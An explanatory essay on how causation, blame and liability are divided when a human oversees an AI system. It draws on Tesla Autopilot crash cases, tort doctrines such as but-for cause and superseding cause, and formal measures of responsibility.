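# Who is responsible when a human and an AI share control: causation, fault, blame and incentives

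## What is shared control, and what does it mean to be responsible for its failures?

A human and a machine share control when each can affect the same action, at once or in turn. For example, a driver supervises a car that steers itself, a doctor reads a scan alongside an AI's opinion, or an employee approves what an AI agent proposes to do. When harm follows, several parties may have been able to prevent it. They include the overseer, the human who monitors, approves or can override the machine; the developer, the company that designs it; and the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use and sets the overseer's working conditions. Which of them should answer for the harm can depend on whether it is judged by law, public opinion or economics.

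A crash in Mountain View, California, is a simple example. On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was on his way to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on, a set of features that keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead. Near a left-hand exit from US Highway 101, the car moved left into the paved wedge between the main road and the exit ramp and struck the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles an hour. This account comes from *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Huang died in hospital. The car had sped up from 62 miles an hour in the last three seconds, and investigators detected no braking or evasive steering, according to *NTSB releases preliminary report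 on fatal Model X crash*. Tesla interpreted the car's logs as showing that the driver had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view and took no action, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020).

### Who acts first, and who can act last

At Mountain View, the machine erred and the human did not correct it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) calls this a missed intervention, in which the first decision-maker makes a mistake and the second fails to step in. In a bad intervention, the first decision-maker is right and the second wrongly overrides it. Either the human or the machine can be the first decision-maker, and four arrangements cover most shared-control systems now in use.

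In cars like Huang's, the machine acts and a human monitors. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can change lanes and make turns, but it still required a driver to watch the road in November 2026, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*.

The roles can also be reversed, so that the human acts and the machine guards. Toyota Research Institute (2019) described a system called Guardian that leaves the driver in control unless it anticipates an incident. It then alerts the driver and may make a correction itself. Automatic emergency braking is a simpler system of this kind.

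In other cases, the AI only recommends and a human decides. For example, an AI marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and nothing happens to the patient until a doctor acts on it. Formally, the doctor makes the whole decision, but the AI has already influenced where the doctor looks.

Finally, an AI agent may propose an action, wait for a human to approve it, and then carry it out. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was built to ask its user before running commands or changing files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. These requests come in long series, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic took it as a sign that users can start approving requests out of habit. On several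 subscription plans, the company has since replaced manual approval as the default with a mode that lets the agent work longer without asking.

| Arrangement | Missed intervention | Bad intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts, human monitors | The car steers at a barrier and the driver does not brake | The car is on a safe course and the driver swerves into a pedestrian |
| Human acts, machine guards | The driver heads for a pedestrian and the system does not brake | The driver is on a safe course and the system swerves into a pedestrian |
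| Machine recommends, human decides | The AI overlooks a tumour and the doctor agrees | The AI marks a real tumour and the doctor dismisses it |
| Agent proposes, human approves | The agent proposes deleting files the company needs and the employee approves | The agent proposes a sound security fix, the employee rejects it, and an intruder gets in |

A bad intervention involves one error, so it is fairly clear where to look for the person or company at fault. Most of the difficulty in dividing responsibility comes from missed interventions, which involve both an initial error and the overseer's failure to correct it. The form of the overseer's failure also matters. Missing an intervention in a car means doing nothing, whereas an employee who lets a bad proposal through has approved it, often on record.

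### Driver assistance, automated driving and the handoff

For cars, much depends on the difference between driver assistance and automated driving. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while the human watches the road throughout. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sums up this level for the public as "You drive, you monitor". A chart from SAE (2022) classes people using driver-support features as driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. From Level 3 upwards, the system drives without constant supervision, though at Levels 3 and 4 only under set conditions. At Level 3, the human must also be available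 to take over on request.

These levels describe roles, which SAE defines by what someone is expected to do under the design, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. In this sense, Huang was driving the whole time. We can use the levels to determine what a driver was supposed to do, but not whether an ordinary person could have done it with the warning and time available.

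They also fit the four arrangements imperfectly. SAE leaves emergency braking out of its scheme because a system that steps in for a moment does not take over the driver's task. Awad and colleagues nevertheless put the guarding arrangement at Level 2 and Autopilot at Level 3, while the NTSB describes Autopilot as partial driving automation, SAE's name for Level 2.

Level 3 depends on the handoff, a transfer of control from machine to human, or back, during a task. When the car prompts a handoff, someone who has not been driving must take over completely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that Google's self-driving programme changed its focus after deciding that it could not reasonably solve this problem. Carmakers have also found Level 3 hard to sell. BMW introduced a system in 2024 that could take full control on motorways at up to 60 kilometres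 an hour. It planned to drop the system in April 2026, following Mercedes-Benz, because the technology was expensive and drivers could use it in few situations, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Both companies are concentrating on advanced forms of Level 2, which require the driver to keep supervising the car.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

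A person or company can be responsible for a crash in at least four senses. Causal responsibility concerns what brought the harm about. Moral blame is the judgement that someone deserves censure or resentment for it. Civil liability is a legal duty to compensate the victim. Criminal guilt means that a person or company has committed an offence. It usually requires a culpable state of mind and always requires a higher standard of proof than a civil claim. In the Mountain View case, being responsible in one of these senses did not mean being responsible in all of them.

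The NTSB attributed the crash to both Autopilot and the driver. Autopilot steered the car into the wedge because of its limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers' attention contributed to the crash. Two state agencies contributed to the severity of Huang's injuries. A metal cushion in front of the barrier was still wrecked from an earlier collision, which the highway patrol had failed to report, and the transport department was slow to make such repairs. The NTSB looks for causes so that it can recommend safety measures, and its findings do not determine who must pay.

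Tesla and Huang's family disagreed from the start about who was morally to blame. Tesla said that Huang was distracted, according to Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024). Fortune's *Tesla sued over fatal crash blamed on alleged Autopilot malfunction* (2019) quotes a lawyer for the family accusing the company of "beta testing its Autopilot software on live drivers". Both accusations could be fair, because a driver can be careless with his phone in a car whose maker has encouraged him to relax.

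In the end, the civil claim was against Tesla alone, and no court decided it. Huang's family sued in 2019, and Tesla settled in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start, for a sum not disclosed in the court filings, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). The driver of a Mazda involved in the collision had minor injuries and could in principle have sued Huang's estate, Tesla, or both. A driver in Huang's position can therefore be the victim in one lawsuit and the alleged wrongdoer in another.

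No criminal conviction followed. The Justice Department opened an inquiry in 2023 into how Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the technology. Criminal law can hold a different party responsible than civil law does. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the same month as Huang's crash, and prosecutors cleared the company but left its safety driver facing possible charges.

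In civil law, what the claimant has to prove depends on the liability rule. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take due care, the level of precaution the law requires, so the claimant has to show what the defendant should have done differently. Strict liability doesn't require this, and a defendant who was careful may still have to pay. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. The defect may be in how one unit was built, in the design, or in missing warnings. In the United States, product liability combines strict liability with tests that resemble negligence. The Huang family's complaint drew on several of these ideas. It alleged that Autopilot was defective, that Tesla should have known the car was likely to leave its lane and strike fixed objects in foreseeable use, and that Tesla should have issued a recall or a warning.

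### The responsibility gap

People have long worried that nobody will be answerable for what machines do when they act for themselves. Andreas Matthias named this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument begins with the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.

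With ordinary machines this condition is easy to apply. The manual specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down their own house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Sometimes no one is responsible, as when a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. The technician is not at fault, and society bears the loss.

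Matthias argues that machines that learn make the last kind of case more common, because their rules change after they leave the factory. In the paper's example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. No one in the building told the lift to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, since the lift had adjusted its own settings in use, and a system that learns by trial and error must make errors in order to learn. Neither party had enough control over that act to be fairly held responsible for it. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility for what they do.

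The argument is weakest where it moves from the particular act to the general risk. A manufacturer that cannot foresee this wait on this floor can still foresee that a lift which experiments will sometimes strand people. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. The paper also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. If they are separated, the gap looks much smaller in civil law, where strict liability does not depend on control over the particular act and a legislature can decide who pays. Blame and criminal guilt are harder to reassign, because they depend on what somebody knew and chose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on criminal law and AI agents, concludes that negligence law and new offences for users who deliberately defeat an agent's safeguards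 could close part of the gap, but that agents' actions remain hard to foresee.

Matthias rejects the idea that a human checker could fill the remaining gap in one example, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. The program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and if every such machine came with an expert, nobody would need the machine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds the practical objection that networks of agents make too many decisions in succession for a person to realistically review each one.

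### The moral crumple zone

Organisations often add the human anyway, which raises the opposite worry, that the nearest human will be held responsible for too much. Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of a technology they had limited control over.

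Elish's fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Plant management had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

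Elish argues that operators get the blame in such cases partly because formal rules stayed the same while control moved elsewhere. US aviation regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Certification also shifts blame to the pilot, because an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handoff goes wrong, as on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, only the human can have failed under that standard. The way people talk about accidents reinforces this, since "human error" in a news report nearly always means the operator's error and rarely the designer's.

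Elish does not think that every accident creates a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and blame went to the software and the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. A moral crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which the operator appears to have had a chance to act. Elish's evidence is a few prominent accidents and their coverage, mostly in American media, so it shows a pattern but not how common it is. Elish also leaves legal liability aside. The Mountain View crash fits the pattern only in part. Tesla blamed the driver, but federal investigators named Autopilot's steering among the causes, and the company settled.

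Matthias's worry about who deserves blame is compatible with Elish's worry about who receives it. If nobody clearly deserves blame, it is convenient to blame an overseer who was present and had a brake pedal or an "approve" button. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which covers AI agents that delegate tasks to one another, warns against inserting human experts into these chains merely to absorb liability.

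A mismatch between role and ability can arise in a private car too. In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to visit her family. Brian White, a lawyer who handles car-crash cases, told Osmonbekov that the older people with most to gain from a self-driving car are "often the ones least able to supervise one". White has a professional interest in such claims, but Tesla itself states in its instructions that no feature replaces an attentive person at the wheel. Under SAE's definitions, drivers whose sight or reactions have declined still have all the same supervisory duties, though they are less able to perform them.

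## When a machine errs and a human fails to stop it, whose act does the law treat as the cause?

When a machine errs and its human overseer fails to stop it, a court will often treat both failures as causes, because avoiding either one would have prevented the harm. The machine's error counts in law only through the conduct of a person or company. A claimant can't sue Autopilot, for example, and has to show that wrongful conduct by its developer, such as selling a defective design, caused the harm. Proving causation means passing several tests in turn, and a developer that wants the overseer to bear the whole loss usually has its best arguments on the later tests.

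American courts take many of these tests from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of case law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The current version is the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, but courts are free to ignore it, and some still follow the second edition of 1965.

### The but-for test

Under section 26 of the Third Restatement, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. This is true even if the harm had other causes, whether innocent or wrongful, known or unknown. Robertson (2009) cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi on the "virtual universality" of this test.

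At Mountain View, both failures pass the but-for test. If Autopilot had not steered left, the car would have stayed in its lane. If Huang had been watching, he could probably have braked or steered away. Tesla said he had a clear view for 150 metres, well over the 96 metres that Britain's Highway Code gives as the typical stopping distance at 70 miles an hour.

The test requires care about what a court imagines changed. For a developer, the court compares the product with a safer design or a better warning, so a claimant who shows only that the software made a mistake has not shown that a defect caused the crash. If no reasonable design of the time would have read those lane markings correctly, the crash would have happened anyway. For an overseer, the court imagines the missing action and decides whether it would have worked. English courts apply the same test. In a 1969 case, a hospital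 doctor failed to examine a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and the hospital was not liable because the man would have died even with prompt treatment. Similarly, an overseer who is looking away when a machine errs half a second before impact may be careless without being a cause. German courts also begin with necessary conditions, asking whether the result would have happened without the conduct.

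The claimant normally has to prove all this. The American Law Institute makes an exception when a claimant sues everyone whose wrongful conduct put the claimant at risk, and can prove that at least one defendant caused the harm but cannot reasonably prove which. The burden of proof then moves to the defendants. A pedestrian hit by a car whose logs were destroyed in a fire could use this rule against the driver and the manufacturer, but only after showing that both acted wrongfully.

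### When either failure would have been enough

The but-for test breaks down when either of two failures would have caused the harm alone. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and only its automatic brakes can stop it in time. The brakes work only if a sensor is working and the driver's foot is off the accelerator. The sensor is faulty, and the driver has left a foot on the accelerator. Either failure alone would have kept the brakes from working, so the driver and the manufacturer could each correctly say that the crash would have happened without their own failure.

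Courts faced this problem long before automatic brakes. In *Anderson*, a Minnesota case of 1920, a fire that a railway had started joined another fire and burned the claimant's property. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, the case became authority for holding a wrongdoer liable even if another cause would have been enough to produce the harm. Lawyers sometimes justified this by calling the wrongdoer's conduct a "substantial factor" in the harm, a phrase that the first two Restatements of Torts adopted.

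The phrase caused trouble because nobody had defined how much was substantial. According to the law firm Morrison Mahoney, the Third Restatement dropped it out of concern that it turned a factual question into one of degree and could make the claimant's burden of proof heavier or lighter than it should be. Section 27 replaces it with a narrower rule. If several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each is a factual cause. Sebok (2024) explains that the section follows *Anderson* and also covers a wrongful cause that coincides with an innocent one. So the driver with a foot on the pedal is still a cause even if mud had blocked the sensor through nobody's fault.

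Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") gives the same result more systematically. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together were enough for the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. In the example, the car's course towards the wall and the pressed pedal are enough for a crash, and the course alone would not be, so the pedal is a cause. The sensor is also a cause by the same reasoning.

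These rules are for unusual cases. Ordinarily, when an overseer misses a machine's error that they could have corrected, the harm requires both the error and the failure to correct it, so neither is enough alone. The American Law Institute states that multiple causes alone are no reason to abandon the but-for test. Massachusetts's highest court came to the same view when it moved away from the "substantial factor" test, as Garmisa (2021) reports.

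### Proximate cause and foreseeability

Almost any event has an enormous number of but-for causes, so courts need a way to limit which ones create liability. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, an online teaching text, gives the example of a driver who carelessly backs into a parked Porsche. The accident makes the car's owner, a trauma surgeon, late to the hospital, and a patient dies after being treated by a less experienced colleague. The driver is a but-for cause of the death, but it would be strange to make him pay for it.

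Courts draw this line using proximate cause. The Third Restatement uses the term "scope of liability" instead, and section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Backing up without looking is careless because someone might be behind the car, not because it might delay a surgeon. English law reaches a similar result by limiting damages to kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. German courts exclude consequences that came about only through a wholly unusual chain of events, and also consider whether the rule the defendant broke was meant to prevent this type of harm.

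Despite its name, the proximate cause does not have to be the nearest one. In most missed interventions the overseer is nearest to the harm in time and space, so a jury that took "proximate" literally would nearly always pick the overseer. Under section 29, the developer's liability depends on whether the harm resulted from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. If a lane-keeping system is defective because it can steer towards fixed objects, a collision with a concrete barrier is plainly one of those risks.

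### Can the overseer's failure break the chain?

A developer can still argue that the overseer's failure was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Under the Second Restatement, which uses this term, a later negligent or even criminal act is not a superseding cause if it was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's negligence, or if its likelihood was the reason the defendant's conduct was negligent (Open Casebook). The Third Restatement drops the term but reaches much the same conclusions in section 34. An opinion from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024) recounts a lower court's similar view that even an intentional wrong does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm fell within the foreseeable risk.

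The exception matters for shared control. Suppose the complaint against a driver-assistance system is that it lulls drivers into looking away and does too little to check on them. A driver who looks away has then done what made the design dangerous, and it would be odd if this relieved the developer of responsibility. The NTSB made this kind of criticism of Tesla's driver monitoring after the Mountain View crash. The argument is weaker if the developer monitored attention well and the driver went to some trouble to defeat the monitoring, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. Even then, the developer would struggle to call this unforeseeable if it knew many customers were doing it.

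The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave a philosophical version of the developer's argument in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that a free, deliberate and informed human act normally breaks the causal chain if it is intended to bring about the harm. In their example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken. If a breeze spreads the flames, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man has caused it. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) discusses it as a kind of superseding cause.

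An inattentive overseer does not fit this description. A driver playing a game on his phone does not know that the car is leaving its lane, has not decided to let it happen and does not want the result. Hart and Honoré allowed that an omission could break the causal chain, so a driver who saw the pedestrian and chose to let the car run her over would be equivalent to the man with the petrol. The driver with the weight on the wheel is harder to classify. He freely made a choice he knows is risky, but he does not know of the particular danger ahead, so on a strict reading his choice does not break the chain.

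Approving an AI agent's proposal looks more like a new act than failing to brake does, because the employee has done something, but the same conditions apply. An employee who approves the deletion of a folder without realising what is in it has acted without the relevant information, and one who has only a few seconds for each request is not acting very freely. Hart and Honoré's principle would relieve the developer only if the employee understood what the agent was about to do and wanted it done.

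American courts apply a looser standard than this, and a merely careless act can break the chain of causation if it is extreme enough. The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Exxon Co., U.S.A. v. Sofec, Inc.* (1996) resemble a missed intervention. The oil tanker *Exxon Houston* broke away in a storm from a mooring made and operated by other companies. Its captain manoeuvred it out to sea, and by 18:30 it was out of danger. He then did not have the ship's position plotted until 20:04, after he had turned back towards the shore, and the ship ran onto a reef. The trial court found that he had decided calmly, without the pressure of imminent danger, and that his final turn was unforeseeable. It held that his "extraordinary negligence" was the sole proximate cause, and Exxon recovered nothing for the ship from the mooring companies. The Supreme Court affirmed unanimously.

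This precedent helps developers, but its facts differ greatly from those of a typical car crash. The captain had escaped the original danger and had an hour and a half to do a routine task, whereas Huang had seconds and the danger was still developing. *Exxon* would fit better if a driver had taken over, driven safely for some time and then made a serious mistake.

Between these extremes, court decisions are hard to predict. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Dew v. Crown Derrick Erectors, Inc* (2006), the judges split over whether a later event was superseding or merely intervening, and one called the Second Restatement's list of factors "rather amorphous". An older New York decision, which *Proximate Cause Explained* discusses with some scepticism, depended on whether a shop owner's "active force" had "come to rest". The court held that it had not, even though many months had passed and four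 other people had intervened. Jurors also bring their own intuitions about causes to these questions.

### The last clear chance

For more than a century, courts in some cases put the loss on whoever had the last chance to avoid the accident. *Butterfield Rides Again* (Hayden, 2000) traces this history from *Butterfield v. Forrester*, an English case of 1809. A man repairing his house had put a pole across part of a road in Derby. A rider left a pub at twilight, rode as fast as his horse could go and hit the pole, although it was visible from a hundred yards and left room to pass. The rider recovered nothing. American courts developed the case into a rule that barred even slightly negligent claimants from recovering anything.

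This was harsh, and courts softened it with the doctrine of last clear chance. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a wagon driver ran into a donkey that its owner had carelessly left tied up in the road. The owner recovered in full, because the driver had the last opportunity to avoid the collision. American courts applied the doctrine in hundreds of railway-crossing cases, in favour of people stuck on the tracks when the engineer could still have stopped the train. Lawyers now present it as an exception to *Butterfield*, but Hayden points out that they once saw both as applications of the idea that the proximate cause is the failure to avoid the consequences of somebody else's negligence.

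Under that idea, the loss from most missed interventions would fall on whoever had the last chance to prevent it, however badly the other party had behaved. A person monitoring a machine would bear the loss after failing to stop its error. If a safety system failed to stop a driver's error, the system's developer would bear the loss, even if the driver had been drunk.

Comparative fault, which divides damages by shares of fault, removed the need for the last clear chance doctrine. Courts had used the doctrine to let claimants recover when their own negligence would otherwise have barred the claim, but under comparative fault that negligence only reduces the award. Mississippi was the first state to adopt a comprehensive scheme, in 1910. Almost half the states followed between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, and by 2000, 46 states had one. Germany had already provided for dividing damages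 in its Civil Code of 1900, and England did so by statute in 1945.

The old approach partly survives. Hayden found that in all but one of the states with "pure" comparative fault, where even a claimant who is 95% at fault can recover the other 5%, defendants could still argue that the claimant's conduct was the superseding or sole proximate cause. If that argument succeeds, the claim fails before a jury divides fault. Hayden thinks many judges keep the option because they dislike compensating someone who was overwhelmingly to blame. In *Exxon*, the Supreme Court saw no conflict with comparative fault, since a court can divide fault only among proximate causes. A developer therefore gains much more by showing that the driver was the sole proximate cause than by showing that the driver was mostly at fault.

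### The four sequences

When a machine errs and its human overseer fails to step in, the law normally treats both the developer's defective design and the overseer's neglect as causes. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, a Florida jury held both the company and an inattentive driver responsible. But the overseer may not count as a cause if there was too little time for attention to have helped, and the developer may not if a court finds the overseer's neglect so extreme that it is a superseding cause.

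When the human errs first and the machine fails to step in, the human is clearly a cause. Whether the developer is also a cause depends on what the machine should have been able to do. In *Djemil v. Tesla Inc*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in 2023, a family's Model X had crashed into a Subway restaurant in 2020. The driver insisted that he had pressed the brake, but the car's data and his own expert indicated that he had pressed the accelerator. The family also argued that three safety features, including automatic emergency braking, should have engaged. Their expert agreed that none had, but said that the conditions for them had existed for only about a second and that the car would have hit the building anyway. The features might have softened the impact, but he had not worked out by how much. The court ruled for Tesla because there was no evidence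 that the features' failure to engage had caused the injuries. A claimant in this position needs evidence that the safety feature would have reduced the harm, but doesn't have to prove that it would have prevented the crash.

Where that evidence exists, the first wrongdoer cannot easily blame the failed safeguard. In *City of Boston v. Maritrans Corporation*, a ship's crew negligently changed course, and the city had failed to maintain a fender system. The ship's side cited *Exxon* and argued that the city's failure was a superseding cause. A federal appeals court disagreed and left both as proximate causes.

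When a human makes a bad intervention by overriding a machine that was acting correctly, the human is a cause of the harm and the machine's earlier behaviour is not. A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 may be an example. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver of a Tesla Model 3 was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on a residential street with a 30 mph limit, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car went straight on where the street ended and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. The driver, who faces a manslaughter charge, had told police that the car was on autopilot, according to Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says* (2026).

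The victim's family has sued both Tesla and the driver over the system's design, as Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, although an override of this kind seems to leave little room for a claim against the developer. A claimant could argue that a safe design would not accept full acceleration towards a house, or that the system confused the driver about who was in control. If either argument succeeded, the developer would also be a but-for cause, and a mistaken override would be one of the foreseeable risks of the design. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not establish what the car would have done if the driver had not overridden it.

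If the human is driving safely and the machine wrongly takes over and swerves, the machine's action is the immediate cause, and the developer is liable if a defect caused it. The driver is a cause only if a careful driver could have corrected the swerve in time. Others may have contributed, such as a repair shop that left a camera misaligned. A careless developer could not use Hart and Honoré's principle to shift responsibility onto the machine, because the principle covers only free human acts. California has also barred the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

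### Tesla's sole-cause argument in New York

In *Miller v Averett* (2026), the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, considered the argument that a driver was the sole proximate cause. In February 2023, Heath Miller's Tesla Model Y collided head-on with another vehicle on Long Island. Miller, his passenger and the two people in the other car died. Miller's widow sued Tesla for defective design and failure to warn, among other things.

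Tesla asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Miller was solely responsible. It submitted a toxicology report that put his blood alcohol at 0.25%, more than three times the legal limit, and an engineer's estimate from surveillance footage that he was driving at 99 miles an hour or more. Tesla argued that Autopilot cannot run above 90, so it must have been off. The widow's expert replied that the footage showed a different car, because it had rear marker lamps that a 2023 Model Y doesn't have. Police could not read the data recorder in Miller's car because fire had damaged it too badly.

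On 27 March 2026, the court refused to dismiss any part of the claim. At this stage, a New York judge must accept the claimant's allegations unless the defendant shows that an alleged fact "is not a fact at all", and Tesla's evidence did not show this. The court did not decide who caused the crash, and Tesla can make the same argument again once the court has more evidence.

The court also did not find that Autopilot was on. According to The Independent's *Tesla claims ‘drunk driver’ caused crash that killed four*, the widow implied in her complaint that it was, and also alleged that the car should have braked automatically. If Autopilot was on, the driver failed to intervene, but if it was off, the claim about automatic braking would mean that the car failed to intervene.

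Tesla also combines two separate arguments. It says that Autopilot was off, which would mean that the system was not even a but-for cause, and that Miller's driving was so extreme that no defect could matter legally. Proving that Autopilot was off would not defeat the claim about automatic braking or the widow's claims about the fire after the collision. To defeat those, Tesla needs the second argument or evidence that a better car would not have saved Miller. It has offered some such evidence, including the absence of carbon monoxide in his blood, which it says shows that he died before the fire could harm him.

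### A score for causal responsibility

Under all the legal tests, a party either is a cause or is not. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a graded measure. It defines a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party alone could change the outcome. A party that is not a cause scores 0. The paper's main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each scores 1/6.

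In a plain missed intervention, changing either failure alone would have prevented the harm. For both parties k is 0, and each scores 1.

The scores are different for the car with the faulty sensor and the driver's foot on the accelerator. Repairing the sensor alone would not prevent the crash, because the foot would still block the brakes. The crash depends on the sensor only after one other change, lifting the foot, so k is 1 and the sensor's score is 1/2. The same calculation gives the driver's foot a score of 1/2.

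| Situation | Other changes needed (k) | Score of each cause | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errs and overseer misses it | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sensor fails and foot stays on the accelerator | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Candidate wins 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Candidate wins 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |

Each score measures how close the outcome came to depending on one party, without comparing that party with the others. The scores are therefore not shares, and a score of 1/2 does not mean half the damages. In a plain missed intervention the scores add up to 2, and no court could make two defendants each pay 100% of a single loss and let the victim keep both payments. The scores in the sensor case are not shares either, even though they add up to 1.

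*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) shows the difference with three players. Players 1 and 3 together can change the outcome, and so can players 2 and 3. All three score 1/2, although player 3 is indispensable and the other two can replace each other. The paper proposes using the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it, which gives player 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. These shares add up to 1, but they would be a poor guide to damages because they leave out how carefully anyone behaved. A driver who was asleep would get the same share as one who had glanced at a mirror, though a jury dividing fault would not treat them alike.

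The scores also depend on how the events are modeled. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model records only who threw, each child scores 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy scores 0 and Suzy scores 1 (or 1/2 under a stricter version of the definition). The same could be true of the brakes. If the software checks the pedal first and checks the sensor only when the pedal is free, the foot blocks the brakes before the sensor's fault can have any effect, so the sensor, like Billy, is not a cause. It would be hard to justify letting a manufacturer's liability depend on the order in which its software runs two checks.

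Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, the degree of blame, that accounts for what a party knew. It is the average of the party's possible responsibility scores, weighted by how likely each situation seemed to the party before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

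An overseer's degree of blame depends heavily on whether it is calculated from what she believed or from what she should have known. Suppose an employee believes 2% of an AI agent's proposals are harmful and approves one without reading it. If that proposal is harmful, her degree of responsibility is 1, but her degree of blame relative to what she believed is only 0.02. If the proposal's text made it obvious that the agent was about to delete the company's files, her degree of blame relative to what she should have known is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects, and they expect a lawyer to argue that blame should depend on what the doctor should have known.

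## When is the overseer at fault, and when is the design?

An overseer is negligent if she took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in her position, whatever she believed at the time. Lawyers call this a breach. According to Lawfare, the claimant must also prove that the overseer owed a duty of care and that the breach caused an injury. Drivers clearly owe a duty to other road users, and doctors to their patients, so disputes about overseers mostly concern breach and causation.

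### What a careful overseer would do

The reasonable-person standard makes little allowance for personal weakness. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case, the defence argued that it was unfair to hold a man of below-average intelligence to an ordinary person's standard. The court did so anyway, as Abbott recounts in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). By the same reasoning, an overseer who gets bored easily cannot expect a more lenient standard.

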